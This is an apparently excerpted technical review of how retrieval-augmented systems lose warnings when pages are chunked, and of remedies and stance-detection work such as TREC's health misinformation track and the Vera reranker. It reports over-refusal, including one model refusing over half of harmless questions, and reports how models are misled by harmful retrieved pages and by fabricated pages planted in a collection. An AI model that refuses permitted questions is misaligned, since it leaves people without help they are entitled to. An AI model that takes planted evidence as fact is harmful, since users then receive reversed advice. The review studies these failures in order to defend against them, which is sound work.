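A model can refuse a question because it is harmful or because the retrieved documents don't answer it. With no documents, Phi declined a question about causing fatal accidents, explained that the request was harmful and suggested where to find support. With unrelated articles, it declined because they were about gardens. Both responses were safe, but the second reason for refusing would no longer apply once a search found a page that answered the question.

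Models generally refused for lack of information more often as the documents became less relevant. A company that tests a chatbot on a collection with no dangerous material could therefore think the model is cautious when it is refusing only because the documents lack the answer. Testing the model with documents that contain the answer is harder and more useful.

It also found a different relationship between skill and safety. The models that were best at answering harmless questions from documents tended to give away less of the harmful information, with a correlation of −0.70. Indira Saravanan and Fraser expected the opposite, because a model that is better at reading documents should also be better at finding harmful answers in them. Larger models may have stronger safety training, but a correlation across five models could easily be due to chance.

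### Almost none of this measures lost warnings

These retrieval experiments mainly measure how much retrieval weakens refusal, by counting how often a model answers harmful questions instead of declining. None of them counts the warnings in the source and checks whether the answer kept them.

RAG-Safety-Bench's first measure couldn't have detected a lost warning, because the judging prompt included an instruction not to let disclaimers or safety warnings affect the verdict. The benchmark also leaves out medical and legal advice, so it has no equivalent of the seizure question.

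In the closest test, a small one, Yu and colleagues gave the Llama model 250 harmless requests. The model's average safety score was 4.39 out of 5 without retrieval and 4.45 with web search, which isn't a significant difference. This is reassuring about refusals, but the test wasn't designed to detect missing warnings, and a few dangerous omissions would barely change the average.

The two failures also need different remedies. Training a model to refuse more often might stop it from helping the forger, but it wouldn't have helped the person searching for seizure advice, who asked a reasonable question and needed an answer that included the "do not".

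### Refusing harmless questions

More refusals can also make things worse for that person. A page of seizure advice mentions injuries, choking and holding someone down, so a system that reacts to alarming words might not use it.

In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) measured how harmful passages affect answers to harmless questions. They combined each question with three, five or seven passages, some harmless and some harmful. In one example, a question about how doctors evaluate chest pain came with two useful passages and one about a fake medical certificate.

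Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4 percent of the harmless questions and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7 percent. Llama refused more as the number of harmful passages grew, and a single harmful passage between two harmless ones could double its refusal rate. It refused questions about chemistry most often, followed by medicine and law, all subjects where people often have good reason to ask about dangers.

The large gap between the models suggests that such frequent refusals are avoidable. The researchers then adjusted Llama's internal representations while it wrote, moving them towards those it had produced when answering harmless questions normally. This cut refusals of harmless questions to 4.3 percent. But the researchers chose the settings that produced the most direct answers to harmless questions, and the 4.3 percent figure doesn't show whether the adjusted model still refused harmful ones.

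These figures may not apply to warning pages. The harmful passages came from collections of harmful instructions, and a model instructed to leave out warnings and disclaimers wrote the harmless ones. A page that says "do not put anything in their mouth" fits neither group, because it shares some vocabulary with the harmful passages but has the same purpose as the harmless ones.

The study of use and mention by Gligorić and colleagues is closer to that case, although it tested moderation rather than search. One older fake-news detector labelled 98 percent of replies correcting misinformation as misinformation, while GPT-4 wrongly flagged 10 percent. A search engine that screened sources with the older detector would throw out nearly all the corrections.

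GPT-4 made fewer mistakes when it recognised that a reply was repeating a claim only to reject it. Across hateful and false claims, it wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of the replies it recognised this way, compared with 15.8 percent of those it mistook for real uses of the claim. Prompts that taught the models to distinguish mentioning a claim from using it reduced these errors, so a system may be able to keep more warning pages without becoming more likely to help a forger.

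## Keeping headings and warnings attached to the passage

A warning can lose its heading through simple arithmetic. Suppose a page opens with a 12-token heading that begins "Do not", followed by six items of 40 tokens each, 252 tokens in all. A system cuts the page into chunks of 100 tokens, and each new chunk repeats the last 20 tokens of the one before:

| Chunk | Tokens | Complete items | Includes the heading |
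|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–100 | 1 and 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 81–180 | 3 and 4 | No |
| 3 | 161–252 | 5 and 6 | No |

Items three to six appear whole only in chunks without the heading. If a question matches item five, the language model writing the answer receives chunk 3, which looks like a list of things to do.

Builders use overlap to prevent this kind of loss. Here it adds 40 tokens but doesn't help, because it repeats only the text just before each cut. *DCD* (2026) recommends an overlap of 5 to 10 percent of the chunk size, which here would be at most 10 tokens, fewer than the heading contains.

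The outcome also depends on where the chunk boundaries fall. If 50 tokens of introduction came before the heading, no complete item would be in the same chunk as the heading. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) proposes tests for this, including one that splits a document again from a different starting point to expose faults at the boundaries.

Copying the heading onto chunks 2 and 3 would add 24 tokens, fewer than the overlap did. The hard part is writing a program that identifies which text to copy.

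### Carrying the headings along

Ordinary splitting methods don't copy headings. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes the default in two popular toolkits, LangChain and LlamaIndex, as recursive chunking, which splits a text at paragraph breaks, then at sentences, clauses and finally tokens, until every piece is below a size limit. This method would probably keep all six items whole, but with a limit of 100 tokens, at least four would lack the heading.

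The resulting chunks pass the usual checks. *Efficient RAG with Intent-Aware Retrieval and Semantics-Preserving Chunking* (2026) lists three: the chunk ends with a full stop or similar mark, its quotation marks and brackets are paired, and it isn't too short. A chunk with items three and four could pass all three checks and still lack a precondition the reader needs. *PIKE-RAG* (2025) warns that fixed-size chunks of laws and regulations tend to lose key conditions in the same way.

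Structure-aware chunking instead cuts at boundaries that the document already marks, such as headings and sections, and keeps list items together. *Adaptive Chunking* (2026) has a language model choose where to cut, with instructions not to separate titles from the text that follows them or footnotes from the text they belong to. A long section may still need several chunks, so some systems also copy the headings onto each one. Yang (2026), in *Structure-Aware Semantic Chunking with Title-Chain Prefixes*, does this in three steps:

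1. Split the document at its section headings, so that no chunk runs from one section into the next.
2. Within a section, merge neighbouring paragraphs whose embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.85.
3. Start each chunk with the document's title and the headings above it.

A chunk from a first-aid page might then begin "First aid > Seizures > Do not do these things". Adding the headings needs no language model, because they are already in the document.

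Yang ran 1,600 queries on a private collection of documents. The mean reciprocal rank, counting only the top five results, rose from 0.374 with a cruder splitter to 0.463 with Yang's full method, so the comparison doesn't show how much the headings contributed. But when Yang removed the headings from the chunks, the top result changed for 86.9 percent of queries. With the headings included, results were 16.7 percent worse on queries designed to mislead the system, possibly because words in the headings counted for too much.

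Two language models judged how well each chunk answered its query, and their disagreement when the headings were missing is more relevant to warnings than the search scores. Their agreement was 0.45 with the headings and 0.04 without them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yang concludes that the judges needed the headings to decide what a chunk was about. A model writing an answer from a chunk without its headings would probably have the same trouble, but the user would see only one answer and no sign of disagreement.

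Builders also have to decide how many levels of headings to keep. *Vision-Guided Chunking Is All You Need* (2025) uses three, because two lost context and four or more broke documents into pieces that were too small. *Web Retrieval-Aware Chunking (W-RAC) for Efficient and Cost-Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) also requires exactly three. If a page has fewer, a language model fills the gap with whichever existing heading seems to fit best. A bad choice could put "Do not" above a list of things to do, or the reverse.

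Copying headings works only if the author has marked them as headings. AdventHealth's seizure page puts "you shouldn't:" at the end of an ordinary sentence above the list, so a program that copied only headings would miss it. Similarly, *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (2025) divided workplace regulations and machine manuals by their tables of contents, but safety alerts often had no usable table, so it split the long ones by length.

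### Searching small chunks and reading whole sections

A builder can also search small chunks but give the writing model more of the page. The system records which section each chunk came from, searches the chunks, and replaces every match with its whole section. If several chunks from one section match, the system includes that section only once.

Keeping the whole section can recover a warning that comes after the passage. For the penny challenge article, copying only the headings would have added "Watch Out, Parents" but not the "do NOT attempt this" below the steps. The whole section would probably have included both.

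The main drawback of giving the model whole sections instead of only the matching chunks is length. Ten matching chunks of 100 tokens add up to 1,000 tokens, but if each comes from a different 2,000-token section, the model has to read 20,000.

*Equipping Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Document Structure Awareness* (2025) reduces this overhead by showing a language model an outline of the document and letting it choose which sections to open. At each step, the model can open a heading that looks relevant, select a passage that answers the question, or stop exploring that branch. Because it reads the headings on its way to a passage, a "Do not" in one of them could affect its choice. But its instructions are to select text that directly answers the question, so "hold the person down" under that heading could still look like an answer to "what should I do?"

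A small collection may not need cutting. *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, a 2024 post by the AI company Anthropic, advises builders to put the whole collection into the prompt if it has fewer than 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages.

### Writing a context for each chunk

For larger collections, Anthropic proposes having a language model write a short introduction to every chunk. The system gives the model the whole document and one chunk, and the model explains where the chunk fits in the document, usually in 50 to 100 tokens. The system puts this introduction in front of the chunk, then embeds the combined text and adds it to a keyword index that uses BM25, a word-matching method.

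In Anthropic's example, the only information in a chunk is that "the company's revenue grew by 3%" over the previous quarter. The added context names the company, ACME, and the quarter, so a search for ACME's results can find the chunk.

Anthropic tested this on computer code, fiction and scientific papers. It measured how often a relevant document failed to appear among the top 20 chunks:

| Search method | Relevant documents missed |
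|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 5.7% |
| Embeddings with added context | 3.7% |
| The same, plus a keyword index with added context | 2.9% |
| The same, plus a reranker | 1.9% |

Writing the contexts cost an estimated $1.02 per million document tokens. The price was low because Anthropic's service could keep a document in memory between requests instead of processing it again for every chunk.

These figures measure search performance, and the prompt specifies a context "for the purposes of improving search retrieval of the chunk". For the seizure list, "This chunk is from a hospital's page on first aid for seizures" would serve that purpose, but it would also make the list look like the hospital's advice.

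A builder could change the prompt to ask whether the document recommends the actions in the chunk and which headings, conditions or warnings apply to them. Because the model reads the whole document, it could include a warning that appears below the passage or in an ordinary sentence above it. Anthropic encourages builders to write their own prompts, but its example is adding a glossary.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* defines the method less specifically, as adding a short summary of the document to each chunk. Anthropic had tried adding general summaries and found they helped very little. They would be especially unhelpful on a first-aid page, where the lists of things to do and things to avoid would get the same summary.

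### Embedding the document before cutting it

Late chunking gives each chunk's embedding some information about the rest of the document without adding any text. Günther, Mohr and colleagues (2024), in *Late Chunking*, reverse the usual order of cutting and embedding. The embedding model first reads the whole document and produces a list of numbers for each token, which reflects the text around it. The system then divides these lists into chunks and averages the lists in each one. If *tⱼ* is the list for token *j*, a chunk that runs from token *a* to token *b* gets the embedding

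(*tₐ* + … + *t_b*) ÷ (*b* − *a* + 1).

In one example, a sentence from Wikipedia's article on Berlin begins "Its more than 3.85 million inhabitants" and doesn't name the city. Splitting the article before embedding it gave the sentence a similarity of 0.71 to the word "Berlin", and late chunking raised that to 0.82. Across four document collections and three embedding models, late chunking raised the average search score with fixed-size chunks from 52.2 to 54.0 out of 100.

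The method has a length limit. One of the models could read 8,192 tokens at once, or about ten pages. Günther and colleagues process longer documents in large overlapping pieces, so a heading in one piece may have no effect on a list in another.

Late chunking changes only the embedding, which is a more serious problem for warnings. The embedding of chunk 3 would reflect the words "Do not", but the writing model would still receive only that chunk's text. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) extends the method to late-interaction models, which store an embedding for every token, but this doesn't add the heading to the text either.

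Late chunking could even make a reversed answer more likely. The items in the seizure snippet, such as "hold the person down", didn't need to mention seizures because the page was about them. Late chunking would bring their embeddings closer to that of a question about seizures, so a system could more easily retrieve the list without its heading. The heading's "not" would probably change the embeddings little, since most embedding models respond weakly to negation.

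The remedies would have these costs and effects in the six-item example:

| Remedy | Cost | Would the writing model see "Do not" with items five and six? |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of 20 tokens | 40 more tokens to store | No |
| Copied headings | 24 more tokens to store | Yes, if the page marks the line as a heading |
| Whole section | 160 more tokens to read when chunk 3 matches | Yes |
| Contextual retrieval | Three requests to a model and 150–300 more tokens to store | Only if the written context includes it |
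| Late chunking | No extra text | No |

*Reconstructing Context* (Merola and Singh, 2025) compared late chunking with contextual retrieval on part of a medical collection. Contextual retrieval, with a keyword index and a reranker, scored 0.317 on a scale from 0 to 1, and late chunking scored 0.309. With only 50 queries, that difference means little. Late chunking's results also depended heavily on the embedding model. In a larger test, one model's score fell from 0.246 to 0.070 when late chunking was used.

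They found no notable difference in the answers a language model then wrote, so better search scores don't guarantee better answers. But the answering test used short passages instead of full documents, so there was little surrounding context to restore. Neither test checked for missing warnings.

### Rewriting a sentence so that it can stand alone

Decontextualisation puts the missing context into the sentence itself. In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) set two conditions for a correct rewrite. Readers must be able to understand the new sentence on its own, and it must be true in the same circumstances as the original was in context. For example, the rewrite of "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final" names the Croatia national football team and the FIFA World Cup.

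The researchers had people rewrite sentences from Wikipedia and sorted the changes into six types:

| Type of edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Replace an unclear pronoun or phrase | "The copper statue" becomes "The Statue of Liberty" |
| Complete a name | "Meg" becomes "Megan 'Meg' Griffin" |
| Remove a linking phrase | Delete "For instance" |
| Add a detail to a noun | "All fights" becomes "all fights in the Ultimate Fighting Championship" |
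| Add a phrase that applies to the whole sentence | Add "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival" |
| Add background | Describe Charles Darwin as "an English naturalist and biologist" |

None of the six is specifically meant to restore a negation or a warning. The closest is adding a phrase that applies to the whole sentence, which the researchers found in 7 percent of 200 examples. In the published examples, these phrases identify where something happened or which mythology a story belongs to.

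Removing linking phrases could even remove some of the context that shows how to read a passage. If an article on ruined pans says "For instance, some people soak them overnight", "For instance" suggests that soaking is an example of something mentioned earlier. Without it, the sentence sounds like a neutral remark about how people clean pans.

The definition covers the seizure list, at least in spirit. Under a "Do not" heading, "hold the person down" means that readers should not hold the person down, so a correct rewrite has to include the prohibition. The researchers' model also received the page title and section headings, so it would have had the information it needed.

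The definition doesn't work as well for the penny challenge. It counts only the sentences before the passage as context, and the explicit warning came afterwards. It also doesn't require a rewrite to preserve what a text only implies. For example, if someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup, the reply that its best result was reaching a final implies that it hasn't, but a rewrite can drop that implication. "Watch Out, Parents" likewise implies disapproval without stating it. A rewrite that began "The outlet challenge is simple" and then gave the steps could meet both conditions and still read as a dare.

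People often disagreed about whether a sentence could be rewritten at all. Agreement was 0.51 among experts and 0.30 among the paid annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two of the researchers later checked 100 rewrites by the best model and 100 by people, and found the context sufficient and correct in 67.5 percent of the model's rewrites and 78.5 percent of the people's. Both the model and the people sometimes left out necessary details, such as the period a sentence referred to. The model also relied heavily on the page title, but it rarely invented facts.

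The method probably handles warnings less well than these results suggest. The researchers chose their sentences so that simple edits would be enough for about 90 percent of them. They had found news and fiction harder than encyclopedia articles, and medical articles harder than those on popular subjects. Readers preferred the rewritten sentence 730 times and the original 426 times, but they were judging answers to factual questions, not instructions.

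Later work uses general language models. *Get the gist?* (2023) gives a model a few examples instead of training it on thousands, and describes the task mainly as resolving pronouns and omitted words. Those omitted words could include a "do not" that the writer puts once above a list instead of repeating in every item.

*QChunker* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole chunks. One language model compares each chunk with the full document to find missing definitions or other necessary context. Another checks the proposed additions against the original text and rewrites the chunk. A missing warning could count as necessary context if the first model flagged it.

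*A New HOPE* (2025), which proposes a way to score chunks of text, says that each chunk should make sense by itself and cover a single idea. It acknowledges that text with significant exceptions or contradictions may not fit these principles. Safety advice often contains these, so it may be hard to divide into such chunks.

### Using the structure of an argument

Headings show how a page is organised, but not how one clause limits another. Rhetorical structure theory, which the linguists William Mann and Sandra Thompson developed in the 1980s, describes such relations between clauses. An analyst divides a text into short units, usually clauses, and joins neighbouring units into a tree, labelling each link with a type such as condition, contrast or reason. Most links join a main part, called the nucleus, to a supporting part, called the satellite.

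Here is an invented warning about a rusty pan, divided into four units:

1. Soak the pan in vinegar
2. if it has no enamel,
3. but never leave it overnight,
4. because the acid eats into the iron.

One reasonable tree looks like this:

- **Whole warning:** units 1 and 2 are the main part, and units 3 and 4 limit them.
  - **Units 1 and 2:** unit 1 is the main part, and unit 2 is its condition.
  - **Units 3 and 4:** unit 3 is the main part, and unit 4 gives the reason.

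*Discourse-Aware Neural Extractive Text Summarization* (Xu, Gan and colleagues, 2019) used such trees in a summariser called DiscoBERT. It selects units instead of whole sentences, so it can leave out unimportant clauses. When it selects a supporting unit, it must also include the main unit it depends on. Selecting unit 4 would also add units 3 and 1, since "because the acid eats into the iron" makes no sense alone.

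The rule doesn't work in the other direction, so if DiscoBERT selects unit 1, it can stop at "Soak the pan in vinegar", without the condition or the warning. The theory treats a condition as a supporting part, and usually a heading too, because a heading prepares readers for the text below it. The rule helps keep the extract grammatical, but it lets DiscoBERT drop the clauses that make advice safe.

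A rule designed to preserve warnings would need to go further:

1. Start with the selected unit.
2. For every supporting unit in the selection, add its main unit.
3. Add any condition, warning, contrast, attribution or heading that applies to the selection, including one that applies to a larger part of the text containing it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to add.
5. If the result is too long, don't show an extract.

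This rule starts from unit 1 and adds the condition in unit 2 and the warning in unit 3. It leaves out unit 4, which only explains the warning.

The third step requires a program to identify each link's type correctly. Xu, Gan and colleagues ignored link types, partly because people agree less about them than about which units are central. Most of their system's errors came from mistakes in the trees. They give the example "Johnny is believed to have drowned, but actually he is fine, the police say," and note that selecting only the middle unit leaves readers wondering who "he" is. Selecting only the first would be worse, because readers would think Johnny was dead.

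DiscoBERT's summaries had slightly higher word overlap with human-written summaries than those from a version that selected whole sentences, scoring 43.8 out of 100 compared with 43.1 on one news collection and 50.0 compared with 48.5 on another. But a summary scores higher on that measure when it leaves out whatever the human writer left out. Readers rated DiscoBERT's summaries slightly lower for coherence, at 3.15 out of 5 compared with 3.30.

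### Discourse structure in retrieval systems

Newer systems use these trees to search long documents. *Beyond Chunking* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds a tree for each paragraph, with whole sentences as the smallest units. A language model summarises the larger branches, and the system then joins the paragraphs into a tree for the whole document. It embeds every sentence and branch and ranks them by similarity to the question. The system selects the high-ranking sentences and adds up to five of the most similar sentences from each high-ranking branch.

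The researchers also tested a control system that worked the same way but repeatedly split the text in half, ignoring discourse structure. When GPT-4.1-mini answered from 400 words of text, accuracy on one reading test was 71.1 percent with ordinary chunks, 72.0 percent with the control and 73.5 percent with discourse trees. Discourse structure seems to help, but only by about 1.5 points over the control.

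Keeping sentences whole preserves a condition within a sentence, such as "if it has an enamel coating", but not a warning in the next sentence, because the system still selects sentences by their similarity to the question. So it could skip the warning in the penny challenge article even if the tree correctly linked the warning to the dare.

*Disco-RAG* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead uses discourse structure after the search. A language model builds a tree for each retrieved chunk and labels the links between chunks. It then writes a plan for the answer, and the writing model receives the plan, the trees and the links along with the original text.

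The paper's main example involves a missing qualifier. One chunk reports 12 percent less flu among people who took vitamin D, and another reports no significant effect overall. The lower rate applied only to certain people, such as adults with a deficiency in winter. An ordinary system might answer that vitamin D prevents flu. Disco-RAG is meant to treat the first finding as conditional and answer that the vitamin may help only those people.

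With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the average score from an automatic judge on a set of questions about long documents rose from 49.3 to 62.1 out of 100. All three parts seem to contribute, since the score fell to 56.2 without the trees, 57.1 without the links between chunks, and 59.8 without the plan.

Incorrect structure may be worse than none. When the researchers randomly changed some link types in the trees, the score fell to 55.5, slightly below the score without trees. They ran each setting only once, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, a program that mistook a warning for an example could give the writing model a definite but wrong description of the page.

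Three graduate students also rated summaries of 15 scientific articles for faithfulness to the source. On a scale from 1 to 3, Disco-RAG's summaries averaged 2.53, compared with 1.67 for ordinary retrieval and 2.88 for human-written summaries. Of these tests, this one comes closest to measuring lost qualifiers, but it is small, and a summary could lose points for any kind of inaccuracy.

Disco-RAG needs several extra requests to a language model. Builders can prepare the trees in advance, but the links and the plan depend on the question. Using a much smaller model for these steps lowered the score only to 60.5. Like a reranker, Disco-RAG can't recover a warning that the search missed.

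### Measuring whether the warning arrives

None of these experiments counted how many warnings stayed with their passages. Yang, Anthropic, and Günther and colleagues measured search results. Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues mostly measured answer quality, and DiscoBERT's main test compared the wording of its summaries with that of human ones. A system could improve on all of these measures while still separating "Do not" from the list it applies to.

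Researchers could test this directly by adapting recall, the measure that shows what a summary leaves out. They would mark which passages on a page each heading, condition or warning applies to, and then check the text that the writing model receives:

share of passages with their warning = passages received with the warning ÷ all passages received that need it.

In the six-item example, ordinary chunking would score 2 out of 6, or 33 percent, if the search returned each of the three chunks to a different user. Copying the heading onto every chunk would raise the score to 100 percent. A second check would compare the answers with the marked warnings, since a model can ignore a warning in its input.

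The researchers would need to mark the correct answers in advance. Yang's two judges could hardly agree once the headings were gone, so a language model that saw only the chunks would be a poor judge of what was missing. *HiChunk* (2025) includes questions whose evidence is spread across whole sections, and a similar set could pair an action with a warning several paragraphs away. *QChunker* provides a set of questions about hazardous chemicals, a subject where such pairs should be easy to find.

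## Detecting whether a source endorses what it describes

Copying headings onto chunks would not have prevented the glue answer, because the Reddit comment had no heading or warning to copy. A language model that receives "Do not" along with the seizure list still has to work out that the hospital opposes the actions listed. In both cases the system has to judge whether the author recommends an action, reports it, jokes about it or rejects it.

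Software for this task takes a passage, the document it came from and an action or claim, and returns a label. These invented sentences about thawing a frozen pipe would each get a different one:

| Label | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Recommends | "Run a blowtorch along the pipe until the water flows." |
| Reports | "One in twenty householders has tried a blowtorch on a frozen pipe." |
| Jokes | "Use a blowtorch, especially if you've always wanted an open-plan loft." |
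| Rejects | "People still take blowtorches to frozen pipes, and every winter some of them lose the house." |

A program that searched for negating words would get the last two wrong. The software also has to check whether the source endorses a specific action. CDC's seizure page recommends rolling the person onto their side and advises against holding them down, so a single label for the page would be wrong about one of them.

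### Stance, truth and reliability

A filter for reliable sites can't replace judging whether a source endorses what it describes, because a reliable page may describe a dangerous act in order to condemn it. A system can also represent a source's stance correctly and still give bad advice, as when it repeats a forum user's sincere recommendation to put ice on a burn and names the forum.

Stance detection therefore protects authors from being misquoted, but readers can still be misled when an author is wrong. Researchers studying health searches have had to deal with both problems. Much of their work comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards agency NIST, where research groups test their search systems on the same questions.

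### How TREC judged health pages

TREC's Health Misinformation Track ran in various forms from 2019 to 2022. In 2021 it asked about treatments, with questions such as "Should I apply ice to a burn?" TREC (2021) instructed assessors to judge three things separately:

- **Usefulness:** whether a page would help someone decide about the treatment.
- **Supportiveness:** whether it would encourage the treatment, discourage it or do neither.
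- **Credibility:** whether it shows expertise and trustworthiness.

The assessors judged stance without looking up the right answer. The organisers had already chosen an answer to each question from a credible source, and they later combined it with the assessors' labels. A page counted as correct if it encouraged a treatment that works or discouraged one that doesn't, so a page that warns against icing a burn would count as correct even though it describes the practice.

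Clarke, Maistro and Smucker (2021), in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, describe how the organisers then ranked the pages from best to worst:

| Preference value | Kind of page |
|---|---|
| 7 to 12 | Useful and correct, with more credible pages higher |
| 1 to 6 | Useful but neutral |
| 0 | Not useful |
| −1 | Incorrect, with low credibility |
| −2 | Incorrect, with good credibility |
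| −3 | Incorrect, with excellent credibility |

An incorrect page that looks excellent is the worst kind, because readers are most likely to believe it. In a letter to assessors, TREC (2022) stressed that a credible page isn't necessarily correct. A page recommending bleach injections could cite many studies and be written well enough to inspire confidence.

The track's measure, called compatibility, is the similarity between a system's ranking and an ideal one. The organisers calculated it twice, once against an ideal ranking of helpful pages and once against a ranking of harmful pages with the worst first. A good system scores high on the first and low on the second, so the summary figure is

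score = helpful compatibility − harmful compatibility.

Word matching with BM25 scored 0.122 for helpful pages and 0.144 for harmful ones, a net score of −0.022. A system that returned only irrelevant pages would have scored higher, at 0.

The organisers also chose to have systems search a version of a large web collection without the usual cleaning, because Clarke and colleagues had often seen cleaning remove section headers and other important material. In the cleaned text, some pages would have lost their "Do not" headings before any system searched them.

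TREC's labels cover only part of what an answer system needs. "Neutral" includes both straight reporting and pages that weigh the evidence without reaching a conclusion, and there is no label for jokes.

### Reranking by stance with Vera

*Vera* (2021) introduced a system of the same name that reorders search results by predicted stance. Its developers found that rerankers trained on ordinary search data might promote harmful pages, because that data consists mostly of credible pages and teaches a model to judge only relevance. At TREC 2020, their best entry scored 19.2 points (68 percent) higher than the second-best team's entry on the main measure.

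For each page, Vera estimates the probability *t* that the page supports a "yes" to the question and the probability *f* that it supports a "no". It combines these with an ordinary relevance score, *s*:

- If the right answer is yes, final score = λ*s* + (1 − λ)(*t* − *f*).
- If the right answer is no, final score = λ*s* + (1 − λ)(*f* − *t*).

The number λ sets how much relevance counts. Suppose λ is 0.5 and two pages answer the question about ice on burns (the scores are invented). The right answer is no, according to TREC.

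| Page | *s* | *t* | *f* | Score if the system has "no" | Score if the system has "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital warning against ice | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Forum post recommending ice | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

Ranking by relevance alone would put the forum post first. Vera ranks the hospital's page far above it, but only if someone has supplied the correct answer, which is "no". If Vera is given the wrong answer, it ranks the forum post first, even though it interprets both pages just as accurately.

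An experiment at TREC 2022 shows how much depends on that answer. The organisers withheld the answers that year, so Vera's team used the language model GPT-3 to predict them. NIST's *Runs* records that the team also submitted runs with every prediction inverted. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Maistro and colleagues, 2022) reports that Vera scored 0.292 for helpful pages and 0.097 for harmful ones with the predicted answers, compared with 0.109 for helpful pages and 0.279 for harmful ones with the inverted answers.

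The top ten results changed too. TREC's *Health Misinformation Track results* show that 58 percent of the top ten pages from a plain reranker given no answer were useful and correct, and 22 percent were incorrect. For one version of Vera with inverted answers, the figures were 34 and 31 percent.

The 2021 results also depended on known answers. Vera's best two entries scored about 0.298 for helpful pages and 0.040 for harmful ones, better than an entry for which people searched for correct pages by hand. But Vera's team had first rewritten each question to match the official answer. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (2024) points out that Vera takes the correct response as an input, which someone searching for health advice doesn't have.

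Pradeep and Lin (2024), in *Towards Automated End-to-End Health Misinformation Free Search with a Large Language Model*, tried to remove this dependence. One method averaged Vera's stance predictions over the top 50 pages and took the majority view as the answer. It was right on 68 percent of the 2022 questions, but answered yes to nearly half of the questions whose correct answer was no. GPT-3 was right on 86 percent with no pages as input. A person who pasted each question into Google got 84 percent right, taking 28 seconds per question on average.

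GPT-4 reached 94 percent when prompted to reason first. Vera's overall score was 0.264 with GPT-4's answers, close to the 0.281 it achieved with the official ones. That is a strong result for questions with a settled yes or no in the medical literature. The approach would help less with a company's internal safety procedure, because the model would have no prior knowledge of it.

Vera could also miss a heading. *H2oloo at TREC 2020* (Pradeep, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes Vera's forerunner, which split pages into overlapping six-sentence segments and judged the stance of only the most relevant one. If the title of a page on frozen pipes fell outside that segment, the classifier would judge the page's stance on using a blowtorch without the title.

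Even so, reranking by stance cut the predecessor's harmful score from 0.075 to 0.015, though its helpful score also fell, from 0.511 to 0.449. Averaging stance with relevance raised the helpful score to 0.490 and left the harmful score nearly unchanged at 0.016.

### What persuades a language model

A system that writes answers from search results has to choose which pages to rely on when they disagree. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan and colleagues collected real web pages that gave conflicting answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Models of the time were influenced mostly by how closely a page matched the question. References, detail and a confident tone made little difference or slightly reduced a page's influence.

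A passage that has lost its warning can match a question just as closely, so it would persuade such a model just as well. A year later, *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models given unreliable evidence used it in their answers, but their stated confidence didn't properly reflect the unreliability.

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed later test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*. They gave six language models 49 of the TREC questions, 22 on COVID-19 and 27 on general health, each with a document. Some documents were helpful or harmful pages from TREC. Others were fabrications from an earlier study, including helpful pages with their facts inverted and new pages written to support the wrong answer.

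They also varied the wording of the question. For a treatment that works, one version mentioned a doctor's recommendation and another expressed disbelief. These are GPT-4.1's percentages of correct answers on general health:

| Document supplied | Question leans towards the truth | Neutral question | Question leans against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 88.9 | 66.7 |
| Helpful page | 97.4 | 98.2 | 93.0 |
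| Harmful page from TREC | 50.9 | 37.7 | 32.6 |
| Helpful page with facts inverted | 39.7 | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Page written to support the wrong answer | 1.7 | 4.4 | 1.7 |

The inverted pages most resemble the seizure snippet, since they look like good pages but give the opposite advice. On neutral questions, GPT-4.1 was right 88.9 percent of the time with no document, so it usually knew the answer, but with an inverted page it was right only about a third of the time. GPT-5 did about as badly, at 37.1 percent. Knowledge from training is therefore weak protection once a warning is missing. Both models did better on questions about COVID-19, perhaps because developers had trained them to resist well-known myths about it.

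A leading question affected GPT-4.1 most when the model had no document. Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that models always do best when the question leans towards the truth and worst when it leans against it, but their results include exceptions. For example, with helpful COVID-19 pages, GPT-5 was right 86.0 percent of the time when the question leaned towards the truth and 95.8 percent when it leaned against it.

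Helpful pages partly protected GPT-4.1 from misleading ones. When it received one of each, its accuracy on questions that leaned towards the truth rose from 1.7 percent to 39.1 or 45.0 percent, depending on the order. When the researchers then supplied eight helpful passages and two misleading ones, GPT-4.1 answered every general health question correctly, unless the question leaned against the truth. With eight inverted passages and two helpful ones, it was right about 26 percent of the time, even when the question leaned towards the truth. These figures are rough because each question shifts them by about four points.

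In another test, a reranker chose the ten passages from a collection that was 77 percent fabricated, because the researchers had added six fabricated documents for every helpful one. About 94 percent of its choices were fabricated, and GPT-4.1 answered only 13 percent of neutral questions correctly. These results are less alarming given how much of the collection was fabricated.

A stance check wouldn't have caught most of these wrong answers, because the misleading pages did endorse the wrong treatment and a model that repeated them was representing them faithfully. Adding good sources is a better remedy, though the experiment with ten passages suggests that good sources need to be in the majority.

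### Checking a draft answer against its source

Vera needs the right answer because its aim is to rank correct pages first. A system that only wants to avoid reversing its sources needs much less. It can compare the stance of its draft answer with the stance of the source, without knowing which is true. A full check could work like this:

1. List every action and factual claim in the draft.
2. Open the original page and find where it mentions each one, allowing for different wording.
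3. Collect the text that could change the meaning: the title, the headings above, the rest of the section and the name of the site.
4. Label the author's stance on each action or claim, and note any conditions.
5. Keep the draft's wording if it matches. Add a missing condition or warning, rewrite an action as a prohibition if the author rejects it, and withhold anything that seems to be a joke or can't be found.

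The second step has to use the original page, because the retrieved chunk may already have lost its heading.

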